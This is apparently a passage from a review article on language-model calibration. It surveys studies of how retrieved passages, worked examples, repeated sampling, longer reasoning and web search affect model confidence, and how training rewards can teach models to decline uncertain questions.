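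The companies don't disclose the sizes of these models, so growth may have contributed. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, which might mean it is larger. But among open models, size correlates with accuracy much more consistently than with hallucination rate. If size were the main cause of OpenAI's improvement, accuracy should have risen by more than the 4 points it did.

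Developers also have a new reason to discourage guessing. The Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and the share of failures in which the model didn't give a wrong answer at 5%. Lowering a model's hallucination rate by 50 percentage points therefore raises its index score as much as answering another 25% of the questions correctly. This is close to the penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues wanted in the scores developers compete on. If hallucination rates keep falling, the cause may be the scoring rather than growth in what models know.

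### Separating size from later training

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. All of Shen's models were further trained to follow instructions, as were the commercial models on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, such training raised calibration error by an average of 13 points, more than many of the differences between neighbouring sizes in Shen's results. A company may also train its small and large models on different data or with different rewards, and outsiders often can't check. Of the four families that Cao and colleagues studied, only Pythia has public training details.

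However, later training may not fully explain why small models state such high confidence, because base models' stated percentages were also badly calibrated. If models copy the way people express confidence in writing, a larger model trained on the same kind of text may just copy it more accurately. Stated confidence would then stay high at every model size, as it did in Shen's study, even if token probabilities were well calibrated.

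A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes on the same text, then give each the same further training. Testing every model before and after the further training would help separate its effect from that of size. Researchers would also need to match the difficulty of the questions for each model, using one set of its answers to choose the questions and another to measure calibration. Otherwise they would select questions that the model had missed by chance, and its confidence would look too high. If larger models still had smaller calibration gaps and higher AUROC on the matched questions, size would explain part of the improvement. If only the further training made a difference, developers could improve calibration in small models without teaching them more facts.

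## Confidence when the text supplied is thin or irrelevant

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match a user's question. It adds the best matches to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer using the passages and what it learned in training. The passages can include information that was not in the training text, such as recent events or the contents of private documents.

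A model trained on much of the internet may answer a question from only five or ten passages. The search program picked them because they resemble the question, so they aren't a random sample of what people have written on the subject. The model can go wrong by treating a few passages as ample evidence, or by ignoring how they were selected.

### What a retrieved passage is worth

Suppose a model is 30% confident in a claim and then reads a search result that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, so the model's confidence should rise to 56%. But if the search would have returned the same result whether or not the claim was true, the model's confidence should stay at 30%.

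Most searches fall in between, depending on how many documents they cover. Suppose each document independently has a 3% chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true and a 1% chance if the claim is false, and the search returns a supporting document whenever one exists.

| Documents searched | Finds support if true | Finds support if false | Confidence after finding support | Confidence after finding none |
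|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 3% | 1% | 56% | 30% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 30% | Almost 0% |

The supporting passage could be identical in every row. To weigh it correctly, the model would need information about how thoroughly the program had searched, which the prompt rarely includes. The last column also matters, because if a good search of 100 documents finds nothing to support a claim, the model should become much less confident in it.

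### One relevant passage among ten

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the passages while keeping the questions the same. They tested a Llama model on English questions and a Qwen model on Chinese ones, both with roughly seven billion parameters. Each question could be answered with a simple fact from a single passage. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the models' stated confidence and for agreement among sixteen sampled answers, excluding questions the models refused to answer.

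| Passages supplied | Llama, stated | Llama, agreement | Qwen, stated | Qwen, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| 1 relevant, 9 irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 5 relevant, 5 irrelevant | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.242 | 0.150 |
| 1 relevant, 19 irrelevant | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.075 |

One relevant passage greatly improved the Brier scores, even among nineteen irrelevant ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models become extremely well calibrated when a relevant passage is present, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that was right 97% of the time and always claimed certainty would score 0.03. The paper's plots of confidence against accuracy are more informative, and they show that accuracy rose more than confidence with one relevant passage. This left the models underconfident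 on most kinds of question, but they stayed overconfident on questions they couldn't answer unaided.

When the models were given only irrelevant passages, their accuracy generally fell, their confidence became more scattered, and they were strongly overconfident. Zhou and colleagues say that calibration got worse, based on agreement between sampled answers, and five of the six scores for that measure in their table support this. But all eight scores for stated confidence improved, so the conclusion depends on how confidence is measured.

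The effect on the answers themselves is clearer. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of questions and got 41% of the rest right. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 36% and got only 17% of the rest right. Right answers therefore fell from 40% to 11% of all questions. The model's stored knowledge hadn't changed, so it seems to have relied largely on the supplied text.

Qwen's refusals also depended little on whether it could normally answer the question. It refused 36% of the questions it could answer and, as the reported figures imply, about 37% of those it couldn't. Some caution is reasonable on the assumption that a competent search would have found the answer. That assumption was false here because the researchers had deliberately chosen irrelevant passages, but the model had no way to detect this. Still, a cautious model that used its own knowledge would have refused mainly the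 questions it couldn't normally answer.

### When irrelevant text raises confidence

*NOVA* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of unhelpful passages: those that support a wrong answer, those on the right topic that don't settle the question, and those unrelated to it. Zhou and colleagues used search software to find irrelevant passages that closely resembled the question, which makes them harder to dismiss.

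In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave models medical multiple-choice questions along with passages from unrelated questions. The models had between 2 billion and about 70 billion parameters, and confidence was measured as the token probability of the chosen option. The table shows the average confidence of five of the models when they answered wrongly, with no passages and with three irrelevant ones placed before the question. Each question had four options, so the lowest possible value is 25%.

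| Model | Parameters | No documents | Three irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 52% | 52% |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 billion | 51% | 80% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 13 billion | 53% | 31% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 38% | 38% |
| Meditron | 70 billion | 40% | 43% |

Phi-3.5 became far more confident in its wrong answers after reading irrelevant documents. Its confidence in right answers also rose, from 62% without documents to 90% with irrelevant ones and 98% with a relevant one. Ozaki and colleagues credit the model with being able to tell whether a document is relevant. The gap between 90% and 98% is consistent with that, but any text at all seems to have raised its confidence.

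How developers trained a model seems to matter more than its size in determining how much irrelevant text affects its confidence. Irrelevant text affected Phi-3.5 more than it did the larger Llama 2, but it hardly changed the confidence of Gemma 2, which is smaller than both. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text, became slightly more confident.

The reliability of evidence is harder for models to judge than its relevance. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence usually lowered models' confidence, except when the researchers measured it by sampling answers. Incomplete evidence raised confidence slightly, and complete evidence raised it more, which is the right order. But models' stated confidence didn't differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence, and on the other two measures, unreliable evidence could have much the same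 effect as good evidence.

### Passages that don't contain the answer

A passage can be relevant and trustworthy without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the supplied text sufficient if it gives enough information for a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer in the text to be true, so a system can check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

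The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text | Right, as a share of answers given with insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 19% | 73% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% | 21% |
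| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 35% | 56% | 22% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the more capable of the two Gemini models, was slightly more accurate than Flash when the text was sufficient, but it gave 21 wrong answers to Flash's 10 when the text was insufficient. Claude had the lowest error rate with sufficient text and one of the highest without it. These models are now old and the samples are small, but the results show that a more capable model is not necessarily more cautious when evidence is thin.

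Supplying text can also make a model more likely to guess. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the same research, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which may be harder. That difference can't explain the whole increase. These questions made up 23% of the question set in which they were least common, so even if they accounted for all of Gemma's errors without text, it would have got at most 45% of them wrong.

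Larger models also declined less often when given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without text and 19% with it. Some of that drop is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. Gemini's 100% was on FreshQA, whose answers can change over time, so it was sensible to decline without a current source. The small model Mistral 7B was already guessing without text. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, its wrong answers fell only from 64% to 59% when it was given text, while the share it declined fell from 30% to 12%.

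On three larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when an automatic check had judged the supplied text insufficient. Some of the answers came from what the models had learned in training, and sometimes the text filled a gap in that knowledge. A system that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

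Joren and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict a model's errors from its own confidence rating and a separate model's label for whether the text was sufficient. Adding the label improved accuracy among the answers given, in some cases by more than 10% for Gemma on the HotpotQA test. This suggests that the confidence ratings did not fully reflect missing information. The label made no difference for Gemma on another test, where its accuracy was very low.

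### Three reports or one report copied three times

If the earlier claim that starts at 30% now has three supporting passages, each independently three times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false, confidence should rise to 92%. If two of the passages are copies of the third, it should rise only to 56%.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests whether models make this distinction. The study asked four models to accept or reject claims, including true and false ones about invented people, about whom the models had no stored knowledge. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and phi4, with 14 billion, accepted far more false claims as the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, even when a note said that the copies came from one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers depended on whether the reports were identical or differently worded, and on information about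 where they came from.

This is some of the best evidence that more capable models handle small samples better. Gemini 2.5 Pro even avoided counting repetitions, whereas listeners in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments on repeated information kept counting them after an explicit warning. But the researchers told the models which reports shared a source. The experiment doesn't show that any model can spot this for itself on the web, where five articles may reword the same press release without acknowledging it.

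*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that models strongly discount exact repetitions. It warns that three AI agents may provide much less independent information than three separate sources would if they use the same kind of model or search the same documents. The paper finds that models adopt an outside source's error more often when it matches an answer they already considered plausible. For instance, a model that vaguely associates a discovery with the wrong scientist is more likely to accept a passage naming that scientist than one naming somebody at random. Stored knowledge can therefore make some thin evidence more persuasive than it should be, and tests that plant arbitrary wrong answers will miss this effect.

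### A few worked examples

The text supplied can also be a set of solved examples. On the learned-uncertainty view, a model given only a few shouldn't be more overconfident than one given many. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested early LLaMA models, averaging over ten runs, and found that calibration often got worse with the first example or two and then improved. The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points for the 30-billion-parameter version, with accuracy in brackets.

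| Examples | Film reviews | News topics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 (61%) | 26.1 (37%) | 4.8 (36%) |
| 1 | 16.3 (93%) | 4.3 (83%) | 23.2 (59%) |
| 2 | 13.9 (94%) | 4.9 (82%) | 29.0 (61%) |
| 4 | 11.2 (96%) | 4.9 (82%) | 28.3 (64%) |
| 8 | 8.0 (96%) | 4.7 (86%) | 28.9 (65%) |

The error rose and then fell when the model sorted film reviews into positive and negative. On news topics, one example removed most of the error. On common-sense questions, where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the error rose and stayed high.

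Most of the error in the film-review result must come from underconfidence, not from overconfidence based on a small sample. With one example, the model was right 93% of the time. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 7 of the 16.3 points of error, and underconfidence must account for at least 9. The model was also underconfident on a test of inference from short texts, for which Zhang and colleagues report average confidence. With one example, its average confidence was 57% and its accuracy was 70%. With eight examples, its average confidence was 58% and its accuracy was 80%.

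One likely reason is that the examples also taught the model how to answer. With no examples, its average confidence on news topics was 21%. If it had divided all its probability among the four topics, that figure would have been at least 25%, so it must have given some probability to other words. A low probability for "sports" may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether to write "sports" or "football" rather than about the article's topic.

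The models were overconfident on the common-sense questions. With four examples, the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models gave nearly all their answers more than 80% confidence, but the 30-billion-parameter model was right only 64% of the time. Larger models were generally better calibrated with the same four examples, but they were worse on one set of science questions. Because the models had reasoned at length before answering, it's hard to attribute their poor calibration to the small number of examples.

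Zhang and colleagues also compared eight different film reviews with one labelled review repeated eight times. Repetition adds no information, so it should not affect a model's confidence. Yet the seven-billion-parameter model's calibration error rose from 9.8 points with one copy to 15.5 with two, and was still 11.1 with eight. With eight different reviews, it was 6.4.

The pattern for film reviews also appeared in LLaMA 2, where calibration error rose from 4 points to 22 with one example and fell to 5 with eight. The pattern isn't universal, because Kadavath and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues note, found that calibration error fell steadily as the number of examples grew. Zhang and colleagues point out that models below 30 billion parameters can perform poorly without examples. A model that starts at chance and has confidence to match is well calibrated, so its calibration has more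 room to worsen when it begins to learn the task.

### Testing whether an answer survives

If a model's confidence doesn't reflect the strength of its evidence, a developer can challenge the answer and see whether it changes. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, add misleading remarks to a prompt, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different answer. They then lower the model's confidence score based on how often the answer changes and how much the score shifts. Answers that rarely changed were usually right, often more than 80% or 90% of the time. Across seven classification tests and six models, the method cut average calibration error from 23% to 7%.

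Part of that improvement comes from fitting the correction to answers that the researchers had already marked. In Shen's study of small models, this kind of fitting reduced calibration error without any distractions. Jawad and Caragea's method did better than the alternatives they compared it with, so the distractions seem to help too. But the correction can only lower confidence, so it would worsen the calibration of models that are underconfident after reading a good passage, like those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

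Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, apply a similar approach to systems that retrieve information from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They found that these systems were often severely overconfident even when the retrieved part of the graph was incomplete. Their method prompts the model to suppose that its first answer was wrong because the evidence was poor, and then to suppose that it had misused good evidence. The method then compares the three answers. This improved calibration on two sets of questions but required several extra runs for every answer.

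Zhou and colleagues address this problem by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model's answer without them seems reliable, the system can use it and ignore poor search results. Given ten irrelevant passages, the untrained model either answered correctly or properly refused 52% of questions with this method, compared with 44% under a simple confidence threshold.

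### Training models to decline

Showing a model examples of "I don't know" isn't always enough to teach it to say so. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the text was insufficient. On new questions from one of their tests, the model declined 2% of the time, down from 12% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. It may have learned mainly that most questions get an answer.

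Zhou and colleagues had more success by training Qwen with irrelevant passages in the prompt. The target was the right answer if the model could already give it and a refusal if it couldn't. With ten irrelevant passages, the share of questions it handled properly rose from 29% to 62%. Versions trained with relevant passages never refused in this test, but they were better calibrated, as measured by Brier score.

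Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, reward calibration directly. During training, the model answers each question several times using the same passages. If *c* is its confidence, measured by the average token probability, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer earns

2*y* − 1 − ½(*c* − *y*)².

The model earns close to 1 point for a confident right answer, and loses 1.05 points for a wrong answer at 30% confidence and 1.41 at 90%.

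During training, the reward for declining to answer a question depends on how the model's other attempts at it turned out. The method applies a Bayesian correction for small samples. It starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then uses the right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the true rate is below 50%. The reward rises with that probability, from −0.5 to 0.5. If only one attempt gave an answer and it was wrong, the probability is 75% and declining earns 0.25. If eight attempts gave answers and all were wrong, the probability is 99.8% and declining earns almost 0.5.

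The researchers compared this with simpler rewards, giving every model the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with percentages worked out from the reported scores.

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 49% | 50% | 0% |
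| 1 for right, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |

Rewarding only right answers eliminated "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues' argument about exam grading predicts. The passages were the same in every row, so changing the reward was enough to move the model from never declining to declining most questions. This strongly supports the reporting view's claim about incentives. CalibraRL gave a third as many wrong answers as the untrained model and about the same number of right ones. But on right answers minus wrong ones, it scored about the same as the simple penalty for errors (14.4 to 14.3), because it gave fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

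Across two models and three tests, CalibraRL reduced the average calibration error on answered questions from 35 points to 24. Accuracy on those questions rose from 51% to 67% because the models declined more of the ones they would have got wrong. The models don't seem to have become less confident. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, their average confidence rose from about 86% before training to 91% after, still far above their accuracy.

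Removing the confidence penalty lowered accuracy among the answers given by only about one percentage point. Training models to decline also transferred unevenly to other questions. After training on a trivia test, Llama gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, where it would have scored better by declining every question.

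## Whether more samples, longer reasoning or search reduces overconfidence

If a language model is overconfident because it judges from too little evidence, giving it more evidence when it answers should help, even without changing its weights. A developer can sample more answers to the same question, let the model reason for longer, or let it search for documents. Searching can supply facts the model never learned. Extra answers and longer reasoning can only bring out more of what is already in the weights, but that may help a lot, since models often fail to recall facts they store.

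### Counting different answers

Sample agreement looks only at the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes account of all of them. The method draws several answers and groups those with the same meaning, treating two answers as the same if each implies the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

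It is zero when every answer means the same thing, and log *m* when *m* different meanings are equally common.

Both measures make a model look too sure when there are few samples. Since *k* answers fall into at most *k* groups, their entropy can't exceed log *k*. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers, so its true entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The entropy measured from five samples is at most log 5, or 1.61, and averages only 1.35 because some of the samples usually repeat an answer. The average rises to 1.77 with ten samples and 2.26 with a hundred.

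Sample agreement also overstates confidence. Each of the ten answers has a 10% chance of being drawn, but the most common answer among five draws has an average share of 36%. If one of the ten is right, this measure is overconfident by 26 points. This happens because the same draws are used both to choose the answer and to measure its support. If the developer instead takes the answer from one draw and counts how many of five fresh draws match it, the average share is 10%, which equals the chance that the answer is right. The contrast Hansson and colleagues found between producing a range and judging someone else's also comes from using the same sample twice.

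In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the bias in uncertainty estimates from small samples, using five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared these estimates with a reference based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities for them. With ten answers, a typical number in this research, the standard estimate of uncertainty was too low on average.

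Their correction uses a method from ecology, where biologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the ten answers are alone in their groups, so the next answer has roughly a 30% chance of belonging to a new group, and the five existing groups cover about 70% of the model's probability. That suggests about seven groups in all (5/0.7). The correction scales each group's share down by 30% and gives more weight to groups that ten draws could easily have missed, which raises the estimated entropy from 1.42 to 1.81.

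McCabe and colleagues combine this count with a second based on how strongly the answers imply each other, because the first fails when all ten answers differ. Their entropy estimate was closer to the reference than two older estimates for every model on all four question sets. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error for Gemma 2 fell from 1.64 to 0.78. No correction can be perfect, because it depends on a guess about answers that haven't appeared. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes another estimator for small samples, notes that entropy has no unbiased estimator in general.

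### Errors that every answer shares

If all ten answers are the same wrong answer, no answer appears only once, and the corrected entropy is still zero. More draws only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. The majority answer is then wrong 79% of the time with 15 draws and 98% of the time with 101.

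For numerical estimates, the limit has a simple formula. If the errors of any two draws have a correlation of ρ, averaging *k* draws is worth as much as averaging

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.25, ten draws are worth about three, and no number of draws is worth more than four. Using several agents doesn't remove the problem if they resemble each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists false consensus from correlated failures among the main sources of uncertainty in systems of agents.

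Even so, repeated sampling makes models less likely to give wrong answers. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had five models answer factual questions up to 15 times and took a majority vote. Accuracy hardly changed for most models, but all five gave fewer wrong answers. The share of questions answered wrongly fell by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for a small DeepSeek model.

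Voting across several samples improved some wrong answers, mostly because "I don't know" won the vote. Of the wrong answers from GPT-5 mini that voting improved on SimpleQA, 74% became abstentions and 26% became right answers. For Qwen3-8B, 97% became abstentions. The extra samples revealed doubt that a single answer didn't show, so voting reduced overconfidence without adding knowledge. It can't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

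### Longer reasoning

Developers can set a budget for how many tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied this budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave the model 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked it to guess each statement's label.

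The model's accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens, and was 41.7% again with the maximum of 24,576. When the researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3, the model's average was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

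Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but their test measured how much Gemini overrated the strength of scientific evidence, which it did more after some reasoning. Overconfidence usually means being too sure of one's own answers, and the model never reported how sure it was of its guesses. A model that labelled every statement "very high" would look extremely overconfident on this test even if it gave each label only a 50% chance of being right. The result also comes from one model, and with 300 statements the early gain of 3.3 points could easily be chance.

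In their broader main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without search, mostly telling them to answer only when sure. More reasoning rarely raised accuracy consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Two models gave fewer wrong answers, mainly because they abstained more.

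For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions that it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005", with invented supporting details, and the date was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that the model's final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The answer still took about three times as many tokens to appear at high effort, because the reasoning was more than eight times as long. The text after the wrong answer first appeared grew more than the text before it.

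### What computation cannot add

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy stops rising. Suppose a question asks for a fact that nobody could infer, such as a stranger's birthday. The true answer *A* can affect the model's final answer *R* only by affecting the training data and hence the weights *W*. Reasoning takes place after that and can lose information about *A* but can't add any:

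*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *W*).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the answer is equally likely to be any of *m* possibilities, a standard result called Fano's inequality says that the chance of a wrong answer is at least

1 − (*I*(*A*; *W*) + log 2)/log *m*.

For a birthday the model has never seen, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a pure guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but no amount of reasoning or resampling can bring the error rate below it.

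This limits accuracy, but there is no matching limit on calibration. If longer reasoning lowered a model's confidence in its guess at the birthday to match the chance that the guess was right, it would remove the overconfidence without improving accuracy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't determine how often a model gives wrong answers, which also depends on how often it answers.

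The theorem doesn't show how close models are to their ceilings either. Zhao and colleagues compared answers given after little or no reasoning with answers given after a few hundred tokens of it. The table shows some of their SimpleQA results.

| Model | Right, without reasoning | Wrong, without reasoning | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 25% | 41% | 15% |
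| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 82% | 22% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 29% | 22% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 77% | 3% | 30% |

With a little reasoning, GPT-5 got twice as many questions right and fewer wrong, so it must have stored many answers that it couldn't produce immediately. Qwen3-8B seems to have had little more to recall, but it still cut its wrong answers by more than half. Gemini answered more questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable. A little reasoning can greatly improve both recall and caution, even if more reasoning adds little.

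### Reasoning that considers alternatives

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning usually improves calibration. They compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places, so one set may be a copying error. The other models show the same pattern.

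Better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), but its calibration error was lower (20.9 points against 24.6) and its AUROC was higher (0.72 against 0.64).

Yoon and colleagues edited one model's reasoning and had the model answer again to find out which part of the reasoning mattered. The edits changed calibration error a lot but accuracy only a little.

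| Reasoning available to the model | Error on TriviaQA | Error on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 10.9 | 26.2 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| None | 15.0 | 35.9 |

Reasoning that led straight to the answer was no better than no reasoning on TriviaQA and hardly better on NonambigQA. This would follow from the small-sample view if considering other answers widens the evidence the model uses. But removing the hedges, although it improved the model's AUROC, also made it more overconfident, so part of the benefit came from how the model expressed its doubt. Adding the word "Wait" to make models think longer didn't reliably improve calibration. That fits Zhao and colleagues' results, as well as Hobor and colleagues' finding that more reasoning widened models' ranges without significantly raising their hit rate.

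*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) also finds that longer reasoning lowers confidence, on tasks where a model has to find as many correct solutions as it can. Other results suggest the opposite. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models at forecasting events, but those models differ in more than how long they reason. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, attribute overconfidence in a small Llama model to long reasoning. They report that the model was overconfident by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget, but that its calibration error was only 1.5 points at the longest budget. Both figures can't be right for the same answers.

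The effect can depend on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made token probabilities worse calibrated in most cases, and in one case the error rose from 4.7 points to 20.0. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all sixteen comparisons. A likely reason is the "tunnel" that Epstein and colleagues proposed, since each new sample can follow a different line of reasoning. If so, reasoning with repeated sampling works better than reasoning alone.

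### Could search find the labels?

Lacombe and colleagues report a much larger effect from search. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could search the web, its accuracy at guessing the climate scientists' labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning.

However, the test statements came word for word from public reports, where the label appears in brackets at the end of each sentence. A search for a statement could easily return it with its label. Lacombe and colleagues describe no attempt to block those pages, and they discuss leaked answers only in the models' training data. The model may have weighed the evidence on each claim or just looked up the scientists' label. A fairer test would block the reports and every page that quotes them, or use statements from a report not yet published.

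The gain is therefore weak evidence about whether search improves judgment. It is even weaker evidence about calibration, because the model again gave no confidence estimates for its guesses.

### The confidence of search agents

Search agents run a series of searches, read the results and decide what to look for next. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers change the evidence an agent finds while keeping the agent the same. It contains about 100,000 documents and 830 questions that are hard to answer without combining several documents. Each agent used either a simple keyword search or a neural network that matches text by meaning.

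| Model | Accuracy, keyword search | Accuracy, better search | Calibration error, keyword search | Calibration error, better search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 35% | 69 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 37% | 30 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 36% | 22 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 33% | 29 | 22 |
| o3 | 49% | 63% | 13 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 70% | 14 | 9 |

Better search made every model more accurate and reduced the calibration error of all of them except o3. But the error fell by less than accuracy rose. Sonnet's accuracy rose by 22 points, while its error fell by only 5. If most of the error was overconfidence, this happened because the models also became more confident when they found better documents.

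Differences between models were larger than the effect of the evidence. With the better search, GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a similar difference between newer agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), which tests commercial search products on questions about the Chinese web, reports a calibration error of 9% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 37% to 66% for the others.

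An overconfident agent's confidence ratings can still be useful. In *BrowseConf* (2025), answers that agents rated 90–94% confident were right at most 53% of the time, but answers they rated below 70% were almost never right. A developer could use such ratings to decide which questions the agent should try again.

Search can also raise confidence when it doesn't help. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a tool and looked only at questions it got wrong both with and without the tool. The table shows its average confidence in those wrong answers.

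| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 mathematics | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, so the act of searching makes the agent more confident in its answer. The explanation is plausible, but search was used for factual questions and code for mathematics, where the model was more confident to begin with. Running code on factual questions, or searching for help with mathematics, would separate the effect of the tool from that of the question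 type. It's also unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than seven billion parameters.

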